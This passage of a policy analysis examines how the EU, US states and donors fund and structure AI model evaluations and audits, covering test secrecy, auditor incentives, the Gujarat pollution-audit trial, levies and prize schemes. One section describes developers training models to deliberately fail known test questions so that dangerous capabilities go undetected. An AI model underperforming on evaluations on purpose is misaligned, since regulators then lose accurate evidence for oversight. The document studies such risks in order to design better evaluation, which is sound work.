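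The Commission's legal duties also favour contracts. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. If it has to investigate a model quickly, it needs a team that has agreed to do the work, and a prize contest can't guarantee that anyone will enter. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model and, if necessary, its source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This solves an access problem that buyers without legal powers face, but the Commission could hardly give this access to everyone who entered an open contest.

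A contest would also have made it hard to keep the tests secret. Every losing team would have kept its test and could have published it or sold it to a developer. The Commission could have made entrants promise confidentiality, but such a promise is easier to enforce against a few vetted contractors.

These reasons are inferences from the work and the law. The Commission does use competitions for some AI projects. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The consortium will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. But the Commission chose the consortium before the model was built, so the Grand Challenge is not a prize for a finished product.

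The Commission still has to judge the quality of the work it buys. In a separate tender for chatbots, it gave itself 30 days to approve or reject each deliverable. If it didn't respond in that time, reports and documentation would count as approved, but software would not. The contractor would have 15 days to revise rejected work. If the evaluation contracts have similar terms, the Commission would have enough time to check that a test runs properly, but rarely enough to find out whether a model that scores high on it can actually cause harm.

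### Why a regulator wants private tests

The notice calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". This phrase restricts who can use or see the tools but does not specify who owns them. Of the three ownership rules discussed for DARPA, buyer ownership fits best, but a contractor could also keep the copyright and promise not to give the tool to anyone else. In both cases, the contractor can't sell the tool to other customers, so the Commission has to cover the full cost.

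Secrecy protects a test against contamination, which usually happens by accident, such as when someone posts the questions and answers in a paper or code repository. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions in a suite without having seen them, but 30% have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score is 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%.

In a test of dangerous knowledge, accidental contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of good behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help a criminal, contamination makes the model look safer than it is, because it has learned the expected answers.

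A developer can also train on a test's questions deliberately. If a high score could lead to restrictions, the developer has a reason to teach the model to refuse or fail the known questions. A model that could answer 60% of them might then score close to zero while still answering 60% of new questions on the same subject. This is probably a bigger danger for a regulator than accidental contamination, because a falsely low score can let a dangerous model through. Keeping the questions private makes this much harder, although a developer that knows the test's subject and format could still train the model to underperform on anything similar.

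A test also becomes less private each time an evaluator uses it. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can in principle record every question the Commission sends. The Commission can forbid this but would struggle to detect violations. It could run the model on its own computers, but it would have to protect the weights from theft.

### What secrecy costs

Users of a public benchmark can report ambiguous instructions and scoring faults like those METR had to guard against. Only the contractor and a few officials can find such problems in a private test, and the contractor has little reason to look for its own mistakes after the Commission has accepted the work.

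Secrecy could cause particular trouble if the Commission uses a test result to justify restricting a model. The developer will want to see the questions so that it can challenge the finding, and a court may well side with it. But once the developer has seen the questions, they are of little use for testing its next model. The Commission may therefore need new questions for each contested case, which these contracts' budgets probably do not cover.

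Other governments may also pay for the same work. If the EU, Britain and the United States each spend €600,000 on a biology suite when one suite would have served all three, they spend €1.2 million more than a shared suite would have cost. Some of the extra spending is useful, because three independently written suites are unlikely to contain the same mistakes, and a leak from one does not ruin the others. Agreement between the suites would also be stronger evidence than three runs of the same test, but governments can use that evidence only if they share their results.

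Keeping a test secret also prevents others from reusing it. Academics cannot extend it, and small evaluators cannot learn from its design. Developers cannot run it while a model is still in training, when problems may be easier to fix. If better tests help mainly by letting developers discover dangers early, keeping the tests private removes much of their value.

### Ways to share part of a test

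The Commission could publish its method and keep only the questions private. The contractors are writing risk models, scenarios, thresholds, a testing procedure and a reporting template, and the notice requires only the new tools to be kept private. Publishing most of the other work would let outside experts criticise the reasoning without seeing the questions. Some biological scenarios might be dangerous to publish, so the contractors would have to remove details.

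It could also publish a random half of the questions. Researchers could then check the quality of the public half, and comparing a model's scores on the two halves would reveal contamination. Suppose a suite has 400 questions, and a model scores 58% on the 200 public ones and 40% on the 200 private ones. The standard error of the gap is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is strong evidence that the public questions have affected the model's training. The same comparison would catch a developer that had trained its model to fail the public questions, because the private score would be higher. A gap of only 5 points could easily be chance, so this check would miss mild contamination unless the suite were much larger.

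Test questions eventually leak or become too easy, and the Commission could publish them once they are retired. Outsiders would then learn whether the test was good, though a few years late. Until then, independent experts could review the private questions under a confidentiality agreement. The Act already provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whose members might be suitable reviewers if they have no ties to the contractor or the developer.

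Sharing secret test questions among public institutes would reduce duplication without making the questions public. The AI Office has some experience working with other institutes. It was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran tests of AI agents for the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But sharing secret questions is harder than running a joint exercise, because each additional holder increases the risk of a leak. If five institutes each had an independent 3% chance of leaking a test suite in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. A government might accept that risk for a general cybersecurity test but not for one that describes how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

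### Who could bid

SamuelK complained in July 2025 that the same consultancies kept winning EU contracts for AI work because they understood the paperwork, even though most lacked AI expertise. His company stood to gain from persuading AI safety groups to bid, although he offered his help free. The results only partly support him. A consultancy won the sociotechnical lot, but specialist non-profits lead or advise on the CBRN lot, where a general consultancy would have had trouble supplying the expertise.

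He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner and thought those with 15 to 50 might manage alone. Bidders also needed at least one significant past project as a reference. These are rules of thumb from his experience, not official thresholds. Requiring past work is a common barrier in procurement, because a group with the best idea for a test may be too new to have completed a contract.

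In the European Commission's chatbot tender, each bidder had to join an official register, declare that no legal ground for exclusion applied to it, and be ready to supply financial and technical evidence at short notice. Partners in a joint bid had to sign a power of attorney for the group's leader, and any subcontractor due to receive more than 15% of the contract had to provide a commitment letter. A large consultancy can spread the cost of learning these rules over dozens of bids, whereas a non-profit that bids once bears all of it for one chance of winning.

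Under the same terms, all partners in a group were jointly liable for the whole contract. If the CBRN lot works this way, the Commission could hold SecureBio or SaferAI responsible for work that FAR.AI failed to deliver. A subcontractor avoids this risk because the lead contractor remains liable for the subcontractor's work. This may be one reason a small specialist would rather be a subcontractor than a full partner, even with less influence over the project.

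Payment dates can also exclude groups with small cash reserves. In the chatbot tender, the first deliverable linked to a payment was due in the fifth month. A group with four specialists costing €10,000 each a month would have to spend €200,000 of its own money before that date unless the contract provided an advance.

Nationality was less of a barrier. The chatbot tender was open to organisations in the EU and in countries that have ratified the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which include the United States and Britain. Subcontractors could come from elsewhere if they were not under EU sanctions. SamuelK described a similar exemption for subcontractors in the AI safety tender, but he relied on an AI-written summary. The success of American groups in the CBRN lot is better evidence that foreign specialists could take part.

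### Suppliers that serve several governments

SecureBio (2026) describes the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an award from CAISI, the American testing centre. It will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, for the Commission and develop new ones to fill gaps. It will also measure how well human experts do, so that the Commission can compare their scores with a model's.

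Reusing an existing evaluation suite can save public money. In a hypothetical example, a new biology suite costs €500,000 to build, but a supplier that already owns one can adapt it for €150,000. If the only other bidder has to build a suite from scratch, the first supplier can bid just under €500,000 and still win. Up to €350,000 of that price is rent. A second bidder with an existing suite would push the price down towards €150,000. A non-profit might spend the rent on further research, which would do the public more good than a dividend, but the Commission would have no say over that research.

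A consortium can make this problem worse. FAR.AI's group combines six organisations with complementary skills, which probably made its bid better than any of them could have made alone. But six capable specialists were then working on one bid instead of competing. In a field with so few experts, the Commission may not be able to have both a strong team and strong competition.

Past work also helps suppliers win contracts for reasons that have little to do with cost. Before Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical contract, it had helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. UK AISI hired its evaluation partner through an existing government purchasing system for AI suppliers, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Each decision may have been sensible, but together they make it harder for a newcomer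 to win its first contract.

In the chatbot tender, the Commission could buy more of the same services from the winner without a new competition, up to 50% of the original value, within three years of signing. The same term in the CBRN lot would allow up to €900,000 in extra purchases. This would help if a new model suddenly required more tests, but it would also strengthen the position of the existing contractors, especially if only they understood the private tools well enough to update them. The Commission can limit this hold-up problem by requiring thorough documentation and having its own staff run each tool before it makes the final payment.

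If several governments rely on the same supplier, they may share its errors. A biology expert who overlooks a dangerous technique in one test suite will probably overlook it in the next. The governments could then mistake their matching results for independent confirmation.

The small pool of experts may also create a conflict of interest, because an organisation that tests models for the Commission may want work from the developers too. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications evaluators hired by developers should have. Its planned workshop on this question did not cover experts appointed by the Commission.

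### Progress by late 2026

As of late 2026, no risk model, threshold, test suite or model assessment from these contracts is known to be public. The contractors are less than a third of the way through a three-year programme and must keep the new tools private, so the lack of public results doesn't show that they have delivered nothing. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the Commission is getting good value.

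The AI Office also needs its own experts to check the contractors' work and keep the tests up to date. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Assuming each safety employee costs €100,000 a year, the unit costs at least €4 million a year, compared with about €3 million for all six lots.

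The Commission expects to offer about 40 more contract posts in the AI Office during 2027, including jobs on its enforcement team. It may postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU budget, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Hiring may be difficult even if the budget allows it. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2025 Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, warned that European governments were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies.

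## When the company being tested pays the evaluator

The European Commission chooses its own evaluators and pays them from the EU budget. A legislature can avoid most of that expense by requiring developers to hire evaluators themselves. This creates steady demand without committing public money, but the evaluator's client would often prefer a lenient report.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

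In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later. Earlier laws in California and New York rely mainly on developers' own disclosures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader move towards independent verification.

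The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. It must also hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied with the law's risk management and disclosure requirements.

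The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. It must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

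The law requires an audit of compliance, not an assessment of the model. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran the biology tests in its framework and responded to the results as promised, but would not have to repeat the tests. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess each new model, but the law sets no minimum. It will therefore probably create more work for auditors than for people who build test suites. Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

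California's governor signed two bills on third-party AI audits in September 2026, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyses the 2025 version of the bill, under which auditors would enrol through the state's Government Operations Agency. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a later draft, which banned conflicts of interest and had the agency handle reports of misconduct.

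A registry sets standards for auditors but does not by itself make developers hire one. It could still improve audits if the state removes dishonest auditors, because auditors would then want to protect their place on the list.

### Evaluation as a condition of sale

A government can also demand evaluations as a customer. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for American agencies, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would give the government the right to evaluate the systems it buys for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The GSA also arranged for CAISI to help it choose benchmarks and test models in real government work.

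The GSA had revised the draft by July. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the draft was better but wanted further changes. They had until 3 August to comment, so the clause was still a proposal at that point.

CAISI's testing of unreleased models is voluntary, but a developer that refused an evaluation under this clause could lose a sale. The evaluator would also work for a customer that wants to know about faults, but an agency mainly needs to know whether a model suits its own work. A model that reliably summarises tax documents might also help a stranger make a weapon, and the agency would have little reason to look for that. The clause would let officials add other criteria, which they could use to put political pressure on a developer. The GSA did not answer FedScoop's question about whether it would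 publish the assessments.

### Why an auditor might be lenient

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the client for another five years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, writing one would cost the auditor $500,000 on average. If being caught in a false report would cost it $2 million of other business, the auditor gains from leniency when the chance of being caught is below 25%. These figures are invented, but they show why a ban on results-based fees is not enough. A developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire someone else the following year.

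A government could make false reports easier to catch, or stop developers from choosing their own auditors. An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat did both.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

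Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the state regulator from 2009. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
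- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of a re-check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% of the re-checks were over the limit.

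The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mostly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to punishment.

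Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the system contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay helped. They doubt that higher fees would have worked alone, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive". The trial was too short to show whether auditors and re-checkers would eventually collude.

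### What carries over to AI

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat let industrial plants do before the experiment, so the same conflict of interest arises. Its formal safeguards are no stronger than the ones that failed in Gujarat. Illinois does require developers to publish redacted audit reports, and a frontier AI auditor may have a more valuable reputation to protect than a small pollution laboratory. But Duflo and colleagues point to American financial markets, where reputation did not keep reporting reliably accurate even though a few large firms dominated.

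Re-checking is harder to transfer to AI evaluation because it requires a true value that someone can measure. Two competent laboratories that sample the same wastewater should get similar results. Nobody can measure an AI model's overall danger this way, and two competent evaluators can get different scores from the same model because they used different prompts or tools.

A second evaluator can still catch some failures. If the first reports that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack and the second gets it to do so, the first report was wrong. Re-checking a model might be easier than re-checking a factory, because the developer can preserve the exact version that was tested. But if both evaluators find nothing, they may have missed the same ability. Paying them for agreement would then reward them for using the same weak methods.

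A government could get around this by testing the evaluators with planted faults, as DARPA tested its contestants. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which the buyer secretly changes something and checks whether its agent notices. To plant faults in frontier models, the government would need the developer's help, and evaluators that find planted faults might still miss natural ones.

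Another difficulty is that there are few developers. With only five, re-checking 20% of annual assessments would mean one re-check a year, so a government would need a much higher rate. Random assignment is also less useful when only two or three organisations can test for a particular biological risk, especially if they hope to win other work from the developer. Assignments should probably last longer than a year, because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors.

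The Gujarat reforms would therefore suit the compliance audits in Illinois better than assessments of models. A second auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether the right executive approved the release. Even an honest audit of this kind might create false confidence in the model. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists this among the risks of auditing, along with developers tailoring their systems to the audit. It also warns that tests of a model's behaviour can't guarantee safety and that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's backing. That last point fits the evidence from Gujarat, where the plants facing the worst penalties made the largest cuts in pollution.

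### Paying evaluators unless they miss something

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to argue that if a government wants evaluators to find danger, paying them for each unsafe developer they catch would defeat that purpose. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every evaluator by default but withholds the money if the evaluator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

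In the model, developers compete to release a new AI system. Skipping safety work makes a developer faster but risks a disaster. An evaluator decides whether to be careful, which costs it one unit of profit, or careless, which costs nothing. Developers see this choice before deciding whether to do the safety work.

The table gives the evaluator's average profit in the paper's main example. The government pays 1.2 units. A careful evaluator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a careless one never does.

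| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the evaluator is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most important. Under a bounty, a careful evaluator deters developers from behaving unsafely, but then it has nobody to catch and can't recover what it spent on being careful. Evaluators therefore stop investing in care, and developers behave unsafely again. Under vigilant incentives, a careful evaluator is paid for deterring unsafe behavior, while a careless one loses its payment when an unsafe system gets through.

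The other rows show when vigilant incentives fail. If developers are always safe, the careless evaluator earns more, and if they are always unsafe, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make care worthwhile. Bova and colleagues also simulated populations of evaluators and developers that gradually copy their more successful peers. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all evaluators were careful when society needed them to be. Larger payments led more of them to be careful but also slowed developers whose work carried little risk. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a later peer-reviewed version, presents the idea in terms of auditors.

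The model assumes that the government always finds out when an evaluator misses something. This is its weak point, and the paper acknowledges that the scheme needs a strong public monitor. Suppose the government discovers only a fraction *d* of the misses. In the bottom row, a careful evaluator earns *g* − 1, where *g* is the payment as a multiple of the extra cost of care, and a careless one earns *g*(1 − *d*) on average. Being careful pays only if *g* is greater than 1/*d*. If the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the payment must be more than four times the extra cost of care. An evaluator that would spend an extra $200,000 on careful work must therefore be paid more than $800,000. More than $600,000 of that is rent, which the government could reduce by getting better at discovering misses.

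A contract would also have to define what an evaluator "should have caught". It would be unfair to withhold payment for missing a danger that no existing method could have revealed, but an evaluator will be tempted to claim that every miss was of this kind. The model also leaves out false alarms. An evaluator that calls every system dangerous never misses anything, so a real scheme would also need a penalty for unfounded warnings. Some misses may only be discovered years later. The government could hold back part of the fee until then, but small non-profits would struggle to wait that long.

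Paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat avoided most of these problems. Every auditor received a basic fee and lost money for errors in either direction, which the re-checks revealed within weeks. A similar scheme for AI would probably work best for narrow tests that a second evaluator can repeat.

### A levy with a public buyer

Developers can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. A government could charge all large developers a levy and pool the money. A public buyer would then use the pool to hire evaluators, and would set their fees and assign them to models.

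| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Each developer, for its own audit | The same developer |
| Gujarat experiment | Research funders | Researchers, at random |
| European contracts | The EU budget | The European Commission |
| Levy with a public buyer | All large developers | The public buyer |

For example, if large developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year, five times CAISI's annual appropriation. A developer with 30% of the revenue would pay $15 million. Its bill would be the same whether its assessments went well or badly, and it couldn't save money by finding a cheaper or friendlier evaluator. A charge for each assessment would work less well because it would give developers a reason to argue that a new model was only a minor update and needed no test.

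Illinois law already provides part of what a levy-funded buyer of audits would need. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a proportional share of the cost of administering the law. But developers will still choose and pay their own auditors. To create a levy-funded buyer, the state would have to raise the fee and let the agency hire and assign the auditors.

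A public buyer could also spend part of the levy on shared methods and test suites, which an audit law does not fund. An auditor competing for a developer's business has little reason to invent an expensive new test, and no single developer wants to pay for a method that its rivals can use for free. If the legislature let the buyer keep unspent money from year to year, the levy could also back an advance market commitment.

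A purchase commitment for AI safety tests could not simply copy the vaccine scheme, which relied on each country's small contribution to screen out useless products. Developers asked to pay part of the price of a test might choose tests their models would pass. A regulator or government institute should therefore decide which tests to use, even if developers provide all the money.

The levy has its own risks. A developer that supplies a third of the buyer's income will lobby over the rate, and the buyer may be lenient with the industry to protect its budget. Setting the rate in law for several years would help, but it would not protect evaluators from the government itself, which may want to hide a bad result or favour a particular company.

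This second problem already affects American policy. Under an executive order from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, funds them, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government whose standards they would be checking.

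## Proposals to pay for AI safety by results

A government could also pay developers directly for making their models safer, using evaluations to decide who has earned the money. *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a December 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the Mannheim research institute ZEW, proposes that the EU do this. It argues that developers keep much of the gain from more capable models but bear only a fraction of the cost when a model does harm. EU law restricts or penalises unsafe systems, and most EU funding for generative AI supports building and using it. The brief found no scheme that specifically rewarded developers for making their models safer.

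### Safety milestones for the EU

Under the ZEW plan, the EU would set a series of milestones with advice from a board of experts. To reach a milestone, a model would have to meet both a safety standard and a minimum level of general performance. The first developer to reach it would receive a reward announced in advance, and the EU would get access to the model. Other developers could still compete for the next milestone, which would be harder and pay more.

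Investors have put billions into larger models partly because performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. Rehse and Valet hope that milestones would lead developers to find an equally predictable way of improving safety, but they offer no evidence that one exists.

The proposal gives factual accuracy, when a user has explicitly asked for it, as an example of a safety measure. The plan also needs a performance measure, because a model that refused every question would never state a falsehood. Challengers would try to make the model misbehave, and validators would judge how far they had succeeded. The proposal predicts that the combined score would be hard to game because the testers would use different methods.

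For general performance they suggest Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They considered this hard to game too, but in April 2025 Meta reached second place with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. A programme with large rewards would give developers a much stronger reason to do the same.

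Paying only the first developer creates another risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. The risk is smaller when developers are racing towards a safety target, but a developer in a hurry would still neglect any risk that the milestone left out. A developer that finished a month after the winner with a better method would receive no payment.

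The EU could require winners to make their models open source, so that others could use the safety techniques. It could also limit the programme to institutions based in the EU. Rehse and Valet would add these conditions only if they did not alter the incentives, which would be difficult to achieve. A company that sells access to a frontier model would probably lose far more by publishing it than any plausible reward could cover. By ZEW's own count, fewer than a handful of EU companies compete internationally in generative AI.

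The plan would create work for evaluators, but it would not directly pay anyone to invent a better test. The EU would need reliable tests before it could offer the first reward. The Commission's current evaluation contracts could supply some of these tests.

### Asking developers how much they would need

The EU does not know how large a reward would persuade developers to compete. Rehse and Valet suggest that developers register for each milestone, and that the EU ask a random sample of them for the smallest reward they would accept. Developers want a larger reward, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

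To encourage honesty, the survey would use choice matching, a method that Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues introduced in *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2019) for questions whose answers nobody can verify. Each respondent also does a second task with a real payoff, which depends partly on their own result and partly on the results of others who gave the same answer to the main question. If people with the same true answer also make similar choices in the second task, a respondent does best by answering truthfully and being grouped with people who share their true answer.

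In ZEW's version, each developer would also state the most it would pay for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. The EU would then offer each developer GPUs at the price named by another with a similar minimum reward. Rehse and Valet expect developers that need larger rewards to value GPUs more, so a developer that exaggerated the reward it needs would face too high a price for GPUs.

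As described, however, the scheme would reward a developer for understating its minimum reward. Suppose a developer values a batch of GPUs at $3 million, while developers with lower minimum rewards value it at $2.5 million. By understating its minimum, the developer would get the GPUs for $500,000 less. In the version that Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026) describe in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, the other respondent's figure replaces the respondent's own bid instead of setting the price. If the seller then draws a price at random, a developer that overstates its minimum could pay more than the GPUs are worth to it, and one that understates its minimum could miss a purchase worth making.

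Even with this correction, developers might not answer the survey honestly. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that honest answers earn respondents the most when respondents care only about the payoffs within the survey, but developers would also care about the reward that the survey helps to set. If an exaggerated answer raised the reward by $2 million, a developer with a 40% chance of winning would gain $800,000 on average. It would have reason to answer honestly only if being grouped with the wrong developers cost it more than that.

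GPUs are also a poor choice because they have a market price. No developer would bid much more than that price, however large a reward it needed, so the bids would reveal little. ZEW's alternative, access to unpublished data, would probably work better.

The small number of developers is also a problem. Choice matching requires at least two more respondents than possible answers, and it cannot use a continuous scale. With five respondents, the EU could offer only three ranges of reward, such as "under €10 million". A respondent would receive nothing unless the other four chose all three ranges between them. Five companies could also agree on their answers beforehand. Rehse and Valet acknowledge the risk of collusion but think careful design could reduce it.

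Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice matching by asking 195 members of the public in Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public spaces. For about half of them, the answer could also affect how much of a 1,000-zloty payment went to a forest charity if the researchers drew their name. This group stated significantly higher amounts, but 58% of them said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% of the others. The method changed people's answers, but the researchers could not check whether this group's answers were more truthful.

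The EU could instead start with a modest reward and raise it if too few developers registered. DARPA doubled its driverless-vehicle prize to $2 million after nobody finished the first race. Some developers might wait for a higher reward, but they would risk losing the current one to a rival.

### Two proposals for donors

In ZEW's proposal, the buyer would be a public body. Two essays from 2026 instead addressed philanthropists, who may soon have billions of dollars to give to AI safety as the value of AI companies rises. Both argued that donors should promise to pay much of this money for results.

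One essay proposed an advance market commitment (AMC) for outside audits, secure computing clusters and tools for examining a model's internal workings. Donors would top up the price AI companies paid for an initial amount of use. The other essay proposed asking experts to list results that would make AI safer and put a price on each, perhaps by dividing play money among them. Lawyers and economists would then work out which results a contract could cover. One candidate was a cheap security measure that independent forecasters judged to cut the risk of someone stealing a model's weights by a stated percentage.

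| Proposal | What it would buy | Who would pay | How the buyer would set the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEW milestones | Access to safer AI models | The EU | A survey of developers |
| AMC for services and tools | Audits, analysis tools and secure computing | Donors, with AI companies paying part | Not specified |
| Expert-priced outcomes | Any result that experts value and a contract can define | A philanthropic foundation | Expert estimates of what the result is worth |

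Audits may be the easiest of these to buy by the unit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, and donors could offer a top-up for each audit that reached a chosen level. But donors would have to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, or they could subsidise lenient ones.

Expert pricing would show the most a donor should pay, whereas ZEW's survey measures the least a supplier would accept. A donor needs both figures. If experts valued a test suite at $50 million and a capable evaluator would build it for $13 million, paying the full value would give the evaluator $37 million in rent. The higher payment might attract more entrants, but they could duplicate one another's work.

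Donors who promised to pay for results would not have to assess every applicant in advance, but someone would still have to write the specification and check the finished work. METR found that checking was the main difficulty even with single tasks. The expert-pricing essay's proposal to spend a few million dollars on design before committing larger sums seems sensible.

### An AMC for test suites

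According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping*, Nan Ransohoff, who leads a $925 million commitment to buy carbon removal, suggests using an AMC when three conditions hold. First, potential suppliers are holding back because they are unsure that anyone will buy. Second, the buyer can at least partly describe the product but does not know who is best placed to invent it. Third, the supplier will need support after inventing the product, until the product has a lasting market.

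Test suites only partly meet these conditions. A buyer can describe much of what it wants, and a finished suite needs regular updates that few customers pay for. But a lack of staff, money or model access may hold evaluators back as much as uncertain demand does, and the government already knows many of the likely suppliers.

A hypothetical AMC could use the following terms:

- The suite must measure whether an AI agent can break into a company's network without human help.
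- It must contain at least 100 unpublished tasks, including 30 that take a professional two days or more. Ten professionals must attempt a sample to provide a human comparison.
- The buyer prepares ten hidden pairs of models. The two models in a pair have similar general ability, but the buyer has given one of them extra training in hacking. The suite must give the better hacker a higher score in at least nine pairs, and each entrant gets two attempts.
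- A committee of five experts with no ties to the entrants or developers judges whether the tasks resemble real attacks. Its decision binds the buyer.
- The fund pays a fixed sum for each qualifying suite, up to a maximum of four. Before it pays, a government institute must choose to use the suite and contribute a small part of the price.

The payment is for the suite, not each use, because copying the suite costs almost nothing. This makes the scheme closer to a prize with several winners than to the vaccine commitment, which had to pay manufacturers to keep producing doses.

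### How large the payment must be

An evaluator that only wants to break even will enter if

*payment × probability of success ≥ cost × (1 + annual cost of capital)^years*

Suppose the suite costs $4 million, including any charges for model access, and the evaluator spends it all at the start. At a 15% annual cost of capital, it must recover $5.29 million after two years. With a 40% chance of success, it needs a payment of about $13.2 million.

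A grant would cover the $4 million immediately. If the funder's chosen evaluators also succeed 40% of the time, the funder spends an average of $10 million on grants for each success, or $16 million if they succeed only 25% of the time. Grants are cheaper if the funder can pick evaluators that succeed more than about 30% of the time.

All of these figures are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows its chance of success, does not mind risk and earns nothing else from the suite. It assumes that grantees work as hard as people competing for a payment, and it leaves out the government's own interest costs. At 4% a year, a payment of $13.2 million in two years costs the government $12.2 million in today's money, which raises the break-even success rate to about 33%.

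Even so, the example suggests that a funder with reasonable judgement should usually prefer grants for test suites. The AMC becomes more attractive if the best suite might come from someone the funder has never heard of, or if grantees would do careless work once they had the money.

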